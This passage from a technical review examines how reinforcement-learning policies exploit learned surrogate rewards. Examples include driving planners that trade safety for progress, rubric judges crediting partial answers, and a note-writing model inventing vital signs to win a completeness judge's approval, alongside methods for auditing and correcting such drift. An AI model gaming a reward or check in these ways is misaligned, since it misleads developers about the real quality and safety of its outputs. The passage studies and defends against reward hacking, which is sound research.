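The table gives worst cases. If the two scores are jointly normal, any positive correlation is enough for an improvement. But in the worst case, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement with 16 draws and not with 64, so a correlation can't be called good or bad without knowing the number of draws.

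The guarantee doesn't cover outputs that the reference policy never produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy and trains the policy against the worst of them. For those outputs, the correlation places no limit on how low the worst reward can be, although a pass/fail rule can't score below zero. If the reward has several components, a developer can compute a correlation for each, but each has the same weakness.

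### Ranking the checks by their evidence

1. **Best-of-N, measured with the rule.** For selection this is simply a measurement of the result, valid up to the largest N tested. For reinforcement learning it isn't enough, as verifiers A and B show, but a surrogate with no gain here has little to teach a policy.
2. **Pairwise accuracy on the training prompts.** This has the most evidence for reinforcement learning. It can rule out bad surrogates, but the results from the 13 reward models suggest that it can't pick the best of several good ones. Accuracy on a general benchmark is much less reliable.
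3. **Rank correlation.** It predicted selection well for real judges on 21 problems. It can't predict a decline, and Reddy and Karmakar didn't test the copula prediction on reinforcement learning.
4. **AUC.** It separated A from B, and there is a good reason why it should matter, since training uses every score. The evidence is still only a few training runs, and the AUC should be computed within each prompt. The ranking measure from design optimisation has a similar rationale and mixed results.
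5. **Calibration error.** The evidence comes from the same few runs, where it can't be separated from AUC. Training that standardises the scores also cancels some calibration errors.
6. **Pearson correlation.** It did far worse than rank correlation at predicting selection by real judges. It does come with a proven guarantee, but only in combination with a limit on how far the policy moves.

None of these studies ran all six checks on the same surrogates and then trained a policy against each surrogate, so the ranking of the bottom four checks is a judgement that one good experiment could change.

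## Does agreement on every component show that the whole reward is safe to optimise?

Many rules combine several component values into one score. A driving simulator, for example, might combine a collision check with a measure of progress. A surrogate of such a rule often has a separate prediction head for each component. The obvious check is to correlate each head's predictions with the rule's values for that component on held-out outputs. The surrogate passes if every correlation is high.

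Checking each component separately can reveal one that the surrogate has learned badly, which a single correlation for the whole score may hide. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to score trajectories, the paths planned for a car over the next few seconds. When they removed written reasoning from the training data, accuracy on collisions fell from 81% to 71%, and accuracy on whether the car stays on the road fell from 81% to 74%. Accuracy on following the navigation command stayed near 100%.

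But training raises the combined reward, and separate correlations leave out how the heads' errors combine.

### Errors in a weighted sum

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components with weights w_k, and the head for component k makes an error e_k. The variance of the total error is

Var(Σ w_k e_k) = Σ w_k² Var(e_k) + 2 Σ_{j<k} w_j w_k Cov(e_j, e_k).

The separate correlations depend on the error variances in the first term, but not on the covariances in the second. With eight equally weighted components whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.035 if the errors are independent and 0.1 if they are identical. Heads that use the same internal features will probably share some errors. An error in the network's estimate of a parked van's position, for example, may make both the collision score and the safety margin wrong.

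The correlation between the predicted and true totals also depends on how the true components relate to each other. For example, two equally weighted components, progress and caution, might each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9 with each other, because a car that drives faster leaves less room. Suppose each head has a correlation of 0.95 with its own component, and the errors are independent of the true values. The true total varies little, since a gain in one component mostly cancels a loss in the other, so errors that are small relative to the variation in each component can be large relative to the variation in the total.

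| Correlation between the two heads' errors | Correlation of the total with the rule |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.56 |

All three surrogates get the same result on the component check.

### Missed violations under a gate

Some rules multiply components instead of adding them. Their reward is g₁ × g₂ × … × W, where each gate g is 0 if the output commits a certain violation and 1 otherwise, and W is a weighted average of the remaining components. The rule gives 0 to an output that commits even one of these violations. If the surrogate misses that violation, it gives the output a reward of W, which can be as high as 1.

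Suppose that 2% of outputs violate a gate, and that the surrogate detects half of these violations and raises no false alarms. Of 1,000 outputs, 980 comply, 10 are detected violations and 10 are missed ones. The gate's head is right on 99% of outputs, and its correlation with the rule is

ρ = (0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.70.

A surrogate can miss half of all violations and still have 99% accuracy and a correlation of 0.70 with the gate, if 2% of outputs are violations and it raises no false alarms. In general, if a share p of outputs violate the gate and the surrogate detects a share q of them without false alarms, the correlation is √(q(1 − p)/(1 − qp)), which is close to √q when violations are rare. In that case, a surrogate with a correlation of 0.9 misses about 19% of violations, and one with a correlation of 0.95 misses about 10%.

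A held-out set also contains few examples of rare violations. A set of 1,000 outputs would contain about 20, and if the surrogate detects 10 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The damage from missed violations depends on how they score on everything else. Suppose compliant outputs have W = 0.8 and missed violations have W = 1, because a car that cuts across a kerb gets further. Under the exponential tilt from earlier, missed violations rise from 1% of outputs to 7% at β = 10, 36% at β = 20 and 80% at β = 30. If missed violations also had W = 0.8, they would stay at about 1% however large β became, and optimisation would halve the total violation rate by removing detected violations.

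The gate's head has the same accuracy and correlation in both cases, and every other head could be perfect. The cases differ only in whether the gate's errors occur on outputs that score well on the other components.

A developer who has run the component check already has the data to examine the whole reward. They can put the heads' predictions into the rule's own formula and compare the results with the rule's totals. They can also see how the outputs with missed violations score on the other components. Like any check on the whole score, these checks are limited to held-out outputs.

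### The NAVSIM driving score

NAVSIM is a driving benchmark that uses recordings of real drives. Its simulator follows a planned four-second trajectory while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula for the original version:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

The newer version has more gates and more comfort terms. *Vault* (2026) gives it as

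score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

| Component | What it measures | Role in the newer score |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | Gate |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | Gate |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction | Gate |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | Gate |
| EP | Progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | Weight 5 |
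| LK | Staying in lane | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, taking recent motion into account | Weight 2 |
| EC | Comfort across consecutive plans | Weight 2 |

C is the original version's single comfort term. The newer version also waives some penalties in scenes where the recorded human driver committed the same violation.

A surrogate that misses a lane-keeping failure overrates the trajectory by at most 2/16, or 0.125, but one that misses a road departure can overrate it by as much as 1.

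The 2% in the worked case is realistic for this benchmark. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing planners' trajectories scored zero in 1.63% of cases on a standard test set. A very small change can also turn a good score into zero. In one scene, moving the requested end point by 5 centimetres changed the score from the maximum of 100 to 0.

Some violations are so rare that a head can score high accuracy without detecting any of them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that the comfort term failed in 0.14% of their evaluations, so a head that always predicted a pass would be right 99.86% of the time. Its correlation would be undefined because its predictions would never vary.

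### IRL-VLA's eight heads

The surrogate in IRL-VLA, the driving system by Jiang and colleagues, predicts eight of the nine components in the newer score, leaving out EC, which needs two simulations for each scene. It turns camera images into a map of features seen from above, reads the features at points along the trajectory, and passes them to eight small networks, one for each predicted component.

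To get varied training data, Jiang and colleagues used unfinished trajectories from their planner, which turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. They added typical human trajectories and simulations that started from several positions in the same scene. The loss adds up the heads' errors:

L = Σ_i Σ_m w_m ‖r̂_m,i − r_m,i‖,

where r̂ is the prediction and r the simulator's value for component m of trajectory i. In practice they used cross-entropy for components with two or three possible values and squared error for progress. Either way, the loss judges each component separately, as the component check does. No term measures the error in the combined score.

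Jiang and colleagues describe the training reward as a weighted sum of the eight predictions, although the rule multiplies its four gates. A sum would give the wrong reward even if all eight heads were perfect, each with a correlation of 1 with its component. They don't state the gates' weights, but if each gate had a weight of 5, like progress, the eight weights would add up to 34. A car that left the road but did everything else perfectly would then score 29/34, or 0.85, and so would a car that stayed on the road and made no progress but was otherwise perfect. Under the rule, the first car scores 0 and the second 0.69 (assuming full marks for EC).

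One reason to prefer a sum is that any gate violation makes a multiplied reward zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training directly on the multiplied score can be unstable and give a sparse signal as a result.

The policy first learned to imitate human driving, then trained by reinforcement learning on the surrogate. The simulator gave these scores before and after the second stage:

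| Component | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (collisions) | 98.3 | 96.9 | −1.4 |
| DAC (drivable area) | 92.4 | 91.3 | −1.1 |
| DDC (direction) | 99.3 | 99.1 | −0.2 |
| TLC (traffic lights) | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| EP (progress) | 83.9 | 96.2 | +12.3 |
| TTC (time to collision) | 97.1 | 96.2 | −0.9 |
| LK (lane keeping) | 98.9 | 98.0 | −0.9 |
| HC (comfort) | 97.6 | 97.3 | −0.3 |
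| EC (extended comfort) | 76.0 | 72.4 | −3.6 |
| **Total** | **74.4** | **74.9** | **+0.5** |

Progress rose a lot, traffic-light compliance hardly changed and the other seven components fell. (The paper also gives 99.6 as the starting value for lane keeping, which would make the fall in lane keeping larger.) If we put these averages into the formula, the gain in progress alone would add about 3.4 points to the total, and the other changes would subtract about 3.1. The total rose by only half a point in a single training run, so it is uncertain whether the training raises or lowers it.

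The largest fall was in EC, the component with no head. A component check can't cover a component that the surrogate doesn't predict, and such components can fall even when the reward comes from the rule itself. Zhu, Qu and colleagues examined driving policies trained by reinforcement learning on rewards based on the original score, which does not include EC. On one set of test scenes, EC fell from 0.76 to 0.33 for one policy, from 0.77 to 0.20 for a second and from 0.81 to 0.34 for a third, but rose from 0.60 to 0.65 for a fourth.

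We can't tell how much of IRL-VLA's pattern comes from drift, because Jiang and colleagues report neither the accuracy of the heads nor the surrogate's score for the trained policy. The drops in NC and DAC could come from missed violations, from the surrogate adding gates that the rule multiplies, or from ordinary training instability.

Three runs used different weights for an extra loss term that keeps the policy close to human driving. With weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the total ended at 73.9, 74.9 and 73.4, so two of the three runs finished below the starting score of 74.4. The run with the lowest weight had the most progress (97.3) and the most road departures (DAC of 90.2). We would expect this if the policy had learned to trade safety for progress, but the differences are small.

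### Training on predicted and computed scores

DriveReward allows a more direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues trained policies on both the surrogate's predicted score and the rule-based score. The surrogate has 1 billion parameters and takes as input one front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the trajectory. It outputs its reasoning and then the scores. NAVSIM's rules supplied the labels for the five components of the original score.

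On 5,000 test trajectories, the surrogate's accuracy on the two gates was 80.6% for collisions and 81.2% for the drivable area. Its predictions of progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.23 on average. From these figures alone, we can only say that it got both gates right on between 61.8% of trajectories, if its errors never coincided, and 80.6%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

The table shows the average driving score before reinforcement learning and after training on each reward. Bench2Drive is a separate benchmark in which the car's actions affect what it sees next, and none of the surrogate's training data came from it.

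| Policy and benchmark | Before | Trained on predicted score | Trained on rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, NAVSIM | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, NAVSIM | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 |

Training on the surrogate gave 56%, 52% and 76% of the improvement from training on the rule. So a surrogate with mediocre results on the component check can still be a useful reward, at least for training runs like these. Chen and colleagues don't report the surrogate's score during training, so we don't know whether the gap was growing.

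The component check would have flagged the gates as a serious risk, because the surrogate misjudged each one nearly a fifth of the time. But policies trained on the surrogate did about as well on the gates as those trained on the rule. The smaller policy scored 97.5 on NC with the surrogate and 96.9 with the rule, and on DAC it scored 91.2 with the surrogate and 91.3 with the rule. Training on the surrogate lowered its progress score, which was 76.6, compared with 80.3 with the rule. The larger policy showed the same pattern.

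On Bench2Drive, comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the surrogate as the reward, and to 14.8 with the rule. The surrogate's errors can't be the main cause of the first drop, even though it looks like exploitation, because comfort fell further with the rule.

Best-of-N gave a different result when Chen and colleagues had another driving policy propose four trajectories for each scene and let the surrogate choose one. The total rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while choosing with the rule would have raised it to 93.0. As in IRL-VLA, progress improved but safety worsened. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while NC fell from 98.4 to 98.0, DAC from 97.8 to 97.5 and TTC from 95.2 to 94.1. The surrogate would produce this pattern if it missed violations in trajectories that make more progress, but Chen and colleagues did not check for this.

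### Scorers that fail when a search uses them

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) is the driving study that comes closest to testing the component check. Many driving systems use a learned scorer to choose from a fixed list of thousands of trajectories. Xu and colleagues instead used a frozen scorer to search for new ones. Their search samples 64 trajectories near the planner's choice, keeps the 8 that score highest, samples again around those, and repeats this 5 to 100 times.

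Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories were accurate on that list and did well in ordinary ranking tests. They include Hydra-MDP, which has a separate head for each component. But when the search used these scorers, it produced worse driving than the planner did without search. The search improved driving only when it used a scorer trained to evaluate freely generated trajectories.

This is good evidence that accuracy on familiar trajectories doesn't carry over to optimised ones, even when the surrogate has separate heads. But Xu and colleagues don't relate each head's correlation to the outcome, so we can't tell whether one head failed or several failed together.

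Adding more candidates can lead to worse selections even without a search. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidate trajectories for six planners, the best available trajectory improved, but the ones a single learned scorer picked got worse.

### High correlation and poor designs in laser deposition

The largest contrast between a held-out correlation and the later result comes from metal 3D printing. In laser directed energy deposition, a laser melts metal onto a part one track at a time, and the order of the tracks affects how much the part warps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose the order.

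Their rule is a physics simulation that computes warping, permanent deformation and surface stress. It combines them in order of priority, so low stress can't make up for excessive warping, just as good progress can't make up for a collision in NAVSIM. The surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees, was trained on 552 simulated orders for parts with 12, 16, 24 or 40 tracks. It predicts the combined reward directly, without separate heads.

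Wu and colleagues trained the policy on the frozen surrogate, then simulated eight of the policy's designs for each size and ranked them against the designs they already had.

| Tracks | Surrogate's held-out rank correlation | Best policy design's rank | Competitive designs, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.82 | 6 (78 existing designs) | 5 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 2 (78) | 4 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 134 (190) | 3 |
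| 40 | 0.95 | 147 (206) | 0 |

(The last column includes designs that did well on other measures, which is why three designs with 24 tracks count as competitive.)

The surrogate had its highest correlation at 40 tracks, where the policy's designs did worst. Larger problems are also much harder, so this doesn't show that a high correlation is a bad sign. Twelve tracks can be ordered in about 480 million ways and 40 tracks in about 8 × 10⁴⁷, yet the surrogate had only 206 labelled examples with 40 tracks. A policy might do poorly at that size even with an accurate reward. The existing designs also include the results of earlier optimisation, so they may have been harder to beat at some sizes.

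The high correlation may also have been easier to get at 40 tracks, where warping varied more and very bad orders were more common. A surrogate can get a high correlation by separating very bad orders from ordinary ones, but the policy needed it to separate good orders from excellent ones.

Across the policy's 32 designs, the rank correlation between surrogate and simulation was only 0.28, compared with 0.88 on held-out designs. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy favouring regions where the surrogate's errors matter more. But they chose the 32 designs for their high surrogate scores, which probably explains part of the drop, because a correlation usually shrinks when all the scores are similar. With so few designs, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

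The correlations in this study are for the whole reward, so they include the interactions between components that a component check leaves out. They still failed to predict where the policy would do well. Separate correlations for warping, deformation and stress would contain less information, so they probably would not have predicted this any better.

### Criteria that combine several requirements

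Splitting a reward into components doesn't remove a gate inside one of them. Suppose a criterion for medical answers requires both naming the drug and giving the dose. Half of the answers name the drug, and 90% of those also give the dose. A surrogate that checks only for the name agrees with the correct verdict on 95% of answers and has a correlation of 0.90 with it. A policy trained on that surrogate could stop giving doses without losing any reward.

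Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found many errors of this type. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A language model judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share met. Three stronger models served as the reference, so the study compares learned judges with each other, not with a rule-based verifier.

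Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often each candidate judge agreed with the reference on single criteria, which is very close to a component check. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. They then trained policies on each judge and examined the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. The table shows the share of these, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

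| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement check correctly identified the better judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. But 83% agreement gave little indication that most of the later gains would be false. The agreement rate covers all criteria in ordinary answers, whereas training changes the answers in whatever ways earn more credit from the judge.

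Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In most of these cases (32.9% of the total), the criterion required both A and B but the answer had only one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

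A developer can reduce this problem by splitting "A and B" into two components and checking each. The developer then has to multiply the two component scores, or the policy can still get partial credit for A alone.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study, including these, seems to have tested the component check directly. A direct test would measure each head's correlation with the rule for a range of surrogates, train a policy on each surrogate, and see whether the correlations predict how the rule scores the trained policies. Jiang and colleagues trained on only one surrogate and don't report its correlations. Chen and colleagues also used only one, and don't report its accuracy for time to collision or comfort. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest, but they used two judges and no rule.

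NAVSIM would be a good place to run the test, because Chen and colleagues have already shown that its rule is fast enough to serve as a training reward. An experimenter could start with the rule's true component values and add errors by design, so that every artificial surrogate has the same correlation on every component. The surrogates would differ only in ways that the check can't detect:

- In the baseline, errors are independent across components, and missed gate violations are a random selection.
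- In a second version, the components share their errors.
- In a third, the surrogate misses the violations that bring the most progress.
- In a fourth, the component values are the same as in the baseline, but the reward adds the gates instead of multiplying them.

Each error must be a fixed function of the trajectory, so that the policy can learn to exploit it as it could exploit an error in a real frozen network. The experimenter would train the same policy on each version with at least five random seeds, and run the true rule on all the policy's outputs without using the results in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a similar testbed for rubrics, which plants known biases in a judge and tracks how they lead to reward hacking.

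If all four versions gave similar final scores, the component check would be safer than the derivations imply. If the third did much worse than the baseline, developers would need to examine which violations a surrogate misses, even if its correlations are high.

Artificial errors may not resemble those of real networks, so a second stage should use about 20 trained surrogates that differ in size and training data. For each surrogate, the experimenter would record the lowest component correlation, the correlation for the whole score and the share of gate violations missed, then test which of these measures best predicts the rule's score after training. With 20 surrogates, a rank correlation would need to be at least about 0.45 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

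## How can drift be limited while a policy is being trained?

Checks made before the policy is trained can miss errors that become common during optimisation. But a developer who still has the rule-based verifier can run it on some of the policy's outputs during training, and use the results to detect drift or to train the reward model further.

### Auditing a training run

An audit repeats four steps at regular intervals:

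1. Draw a random sample of the policy's latest outputs, from as many different prompts as possible.
2. Run the rule on them.
3. Plot the average surrogate score and the average rule score against training steps.
4. If the rule's score stalls or falls while the surrogate's keeps climbing, either stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint, or refit the surrogate on the new labels and continue.

The gap between the surrogate's score and the rule's score can widen while the rule's score is still rising, so a widening gap isn't by itself a reason to stop training. This happens when the surrogate's errors only slow progress, as in the jointly Gaussian case.

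The number of outputs to rescore depends on how often the two scorers disagree. If both give pass/fail verdicts, let d be the surrogate's verdict minus the rule's: 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 where they agree. The average of d is the gap g. If they disagree on a share D of outputs, the variance of d is D − g², and the sample size needed to detect the gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (D − g²) / g².

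The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 5 percentage points, n is about 150 if the scorers disagree on 5% of outputs, 310 if they disagree on 10%, and 620 if they disagree on 20%. These sample sizes apply only if both scorers judge the same outputs. Comparing the surrogate's pass rate on one sample with the rule's on another would require about 1,570 outputs in each, if roughly half of them pass.

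Most surrogates have some gap from the start, and detecting a 5-point increase between two checkpoints takes about twice as many outputs at each checkpoint. Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. If each audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 audits is 64%. Keeping that overall chance near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of outputs needed from 310 to about 580.

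A fast test suite can easily handle this many runs, but 310 runs of the orange-peeling simulator, at 156 seconds each, would take over 13 hours one after another. An audit of this size will usually miss an exploit that is still rare. But an exploit that lowers the pass rate by 5 points must appear in at least 5% of outputs, or about 15 of the 310.

### Refitting on the policy's own outputs

In their small program-synthesis test bed, Reddy and Karmakar drew 512 programs in each round and ran the 32 that the surrogate scored highest. They then refitted the surrogate with those results added to its training data. Over ten rounds, the true score of the top selection rose from 0.154 to 0.306. When they kept the surrogate frozen, the score fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

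Refitting also helped the directed search that had stalled at a true score of 0.178 with the frozen surrogate. The search reached 0.297 when the surrogate was refitted every 25 steps on 25 of the programs visited. That is still far below its result when guided by execution, because a linear surrogate can't distinguish programs with the same features, however many labels it is fitted to. In the larger domain, a search that detected each refit and moved to regions without labels ended with a gap of 0.039, compared with 0.264 against a frozen surrogate.

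Reddy and Karmakar found that training a good surrogate took far fewer labels when they labelled the top-scored programs instead of random ones. They measured how close selection by the surrogate came to selection by execution, averaged over a range of N. In the small domain, 150 labels on top-scored programs gave a better surrogate than 1,500 on random programs, and in the larger domain 300 gave a better one than 3,000. Labelling the programs on which several surrogates disagreed, a common alternative, was hardly better than labelling at random.

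The tenfold reduction in labels did not hold for human-written Python, where 240 labels on top-scored programs gave a score of 0.144 and 720 random labels gave 0.170, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ruled out two explanations: that the surrogate was too weak to choose useful programs, and that its choices were too narrow. Each synthetic task had its own surrogate, but the Python surrogate had to score problems it had never seen, so labels that correct it on some programs may worsen its ranking of others. A surrogate used for policy training usually has to score unseen problems too, so a developer can't count on a tenfold reduction.

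How the surrogate learns from the new labels also matters. Showing a language-model judge a list of its own past errors raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. Fitting a small model on the judge's score and features of the code cut it to 0.146.

The study compared four reinforcement learning runs. The first used a frozen surrogate as the reward. In the next two, the surrogate was refitted every 25 steps on 10% of the recent outputs, with labels from the real tests in one run and from a language model in the other. The fourth used the tests themselves as the reward.

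| Reward | Surrogate score at end | Executed score at end | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen surrogate | 0.615 | 0.063 | 1.35 |
| Refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.44 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.10 |
| Tests on every output | – | 0.460 | – |

Running the tests on a tenth of the outputs gave 86% of the final score achieved by running them on all outputs. The source of the labels also seems to matter, since the language model's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. Each reward was used in only one run, so the difference between 0.288 and 0.397 is much less certain than the difference between either of them and 0.063.

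Reddy and Karmakar hoped the same labels could also be used to detect when the gap was large. They predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the surrogate's average error on newly labelled outputs and the size of the gap, but the correlation over 15 refits was 0.06.

One possible reason is that the alarm used the absolute error, which counts overestimates and underestimates alike. A surrogate that scores every output 0.5 has an absolute error of 0.5 on a pass/fail rule, but its gap is zero if half the outputs pass. The signed difference d in the audit above avoids this problem because its average is the gap.

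### Finding the errors before the policy does

Refitting the reward model during training repairs errors that the policy has already begun to exploit. A developer could instead collect labels before the main run, but labels on the base model's outputs helped little in the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues. They propose envelope sampling, which draws the outputs to be labelled from a distribution that covers every policy that optimisation could plausibly produce.

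The method comes from a bound on regret, the loss from optimising against an imperfect surrogate instead of the rule. Let q be the distribution from which the labelled outputs come, and s′ the surrogate after correction. Let J(π) = E[r] − KL(π ‖ π₀)/β be the penalised objective with the rule as the reward. Then

J(π_r) − J(π_s′) ≤ (β/2) · C(q) · Var_q(r − s′),

where π_r and π_s′ are the best policies for the rule and for the corrected surrogate. The variance measures the errors that remain on outputs drawn from q. (An error that is the same for every output doesn't matter, because it leaves the policy unchanged.) C(q) is the coverage factor, the largest value of π(y)/q(y) over every output y and every candidate policy π. It is large if some policy could make an output common that q rarely produces.

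In the worked example, 0.1% of the base model's outputs are exploits. If β = 5 and the candidates are the policies optimised against the surrogate, the rule, or any mixture of the two, exploits can grow to 22.8% of outputs. Labelling the base model's outputs therefore gives a coverage factor of 228.

The envelope gives each output the highest probability that any candidate gives it, then rescales the total to 1. The highest shares here are 99.3% for passes, 0.7% for ordinary failures and 22.8% for exploits, which add up to 122.8%. After rescaling, exploits make up 18.6% of the envelope, and the coverage factor is only 1.23. Twenty outputs from the envelope have a 98% chance of including an exploit, compared with 2% for twenty from the base model.

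Nobody knows π_r in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the rule and the corrected surrogate both lie within a set distance of the current surrogate, and they cover every reward within that distance. They acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this assumption. However, a developer with a rule-based verifier can verify it if all the scores lie between 0 and 1, because the errors then lie between −1 and 1, so their range can't exceed 2 and their standard deviation can't exceed 1.

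The sampling procedure is fairly simple:

1. Optimise a policy against the current, uncorrected surrogate.
2. Draw an output from this policy and compute its probability p.
3. Accept or discard the output at random, with a higher chance of acceptance when p is small.
4. Repeat until there are enough accepted outputs, then label them.

The acceptance rule makes each output appear in proportion to p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−βσ)). This is the probability the output would have if its surrogate score were higher by σ, the largest correction the assumption allows.

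To compare label requirements, they analyse a case with K separate exploits, in which each label corrects only its own output. With 100 equally likely exploits, finding them all takes about 520 draws on average if nearly every draw is an exploit, and about 52,000 if only 1% are. In general, finding them all takes about 1/ε times as many draws from the base model as from the envelope, where ε is the share of exploits among the base model's outputs. The trivia experiment fits this ratio well. Finding all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model, which was wrong about 3% of the time. After 256 labels from the envelope, the optimised model's error rate was 2.1%.

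A more realistic experiment used clinical notes. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored them. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note writer then trained using the revised judge. The table gives averages over three runs.

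| Note writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The labels and quality scores came from a stronger language model, not from physicians or a program.

Much of the benefit may come from the first step of the procedure. When Dandapanthula and colleagues skipped the acceptance step and labelled ordinary outputs of the policy optimised against the judge, a shorter training run produced severe fabrications in 1 of 192 notes, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the base model. The acceptance step clearly helped in a simulation where the surrogate overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. Without it, the optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated output, so the labels left the other three uncorrected.

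Like envelope sampling, conservative objective models search for the outputs that optimisation would favour, but they lower those outputs' scores without using labels. Envelope sampling needs labels, which let it keep a high score when that score is correct.

### Using the rule and a learned model together

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model together at every step. Its rule is a program that checks maths answers. In their tests, 96% of the answers the rule accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers, so the method relies on its acceptances more than its rejections. For each question, a language model takes an answer that the rule accepts and rewrites it to reach a wrong result, which the rule must reject. The reward model is then trained to score the original above the rewritten version.

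| Policy | Before training | Rule as reward | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.9 | 57.5 | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

These are average accuracies on five maths benchmarks. With the Qwen policy, the frozen reward model gave scores near 1 from about step 120, while the policy's accuracy fell. Scores from Cooper's reward model stayed around 0.5. That model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 90% throughout, so the updates didn't damage it.

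It isn't obvious why the method prevents exploitation. The wrong answers in its training pairs are edited versions of correct ones, so the reward model never trains on the outputs that fool it. Perhaps the pairs make its scores depend more on the final answer, or constant changes to the reward model make any one exploit unreliable. Hong and colleagues also have to run the rule at every step, so the method would save very little time if the rule were slow. They gain only about half a point over using the rule itself as the reward.

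*R2E-Gym*, by Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), achieved a larger gain by combining two imperfect checks to select among 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. One check ran tests written by a model, and the other was a learned verifier that read the attempt. Selecting by either check alone levelled off at 42–43% of issues resolved, and combining them reached 51%. The generated tests often couldn't separate good patches from bad ones, while the learned verifier's scores were influenced by things like the agent's stated reasoning. Jain and colleagues did not use the combination as a training reward, and a policy trained on it could learn to exploit both checks.

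For training, simply blending the two scores can make learning unstable, according to Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. In their method, HERO, the rule sorts the answers to each prompt into passes and failures, and the reward model only ranks answers within each group. If x is an answer's position between the lowest score in its group (0) and the highest (1), the reward is

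- −a + 2ax for an answer that the rule rejects
- 1 − b + 2bx for an answer that it accepts.

When a and b are both 0.05, failing answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A failing answer therefore can't score higher than a passing one, however much the reward model overrates it. HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

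A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with HERO on problems with easily checked answers averaged 62.0 on four maths benchmarks, compared with 58.3 using the rule alone and 56.4 using the reward model alone. Most of the gain came from ranking the failures, which by itself raised the average from 59.4 to 61.4. Ranking only the passes raised it to 60.3.

With this ranking of failures, a policy could still learn to exploit the reward model on prompts it never solves. If all 16 answers to a hard prompt fail, the differences between their rewards come entirely from the reward model. DeepSeek-R1's advantage formula then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels a. Even a tiny difference in reward therefore produces a full-sized update, however narrow the band is. Tao and colleagues didn't see a collapse, but a developer using this method should audit unsolved prompts separately.

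### Training for the worst case

All of these methods collect new results from the rule. The worst-case training by Liu and colleagues relies instead on the correlation ρ between surrogate and rule. Rescale the surrogate's score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model. The policy then maximises

ρ · E[s] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E[s]²),

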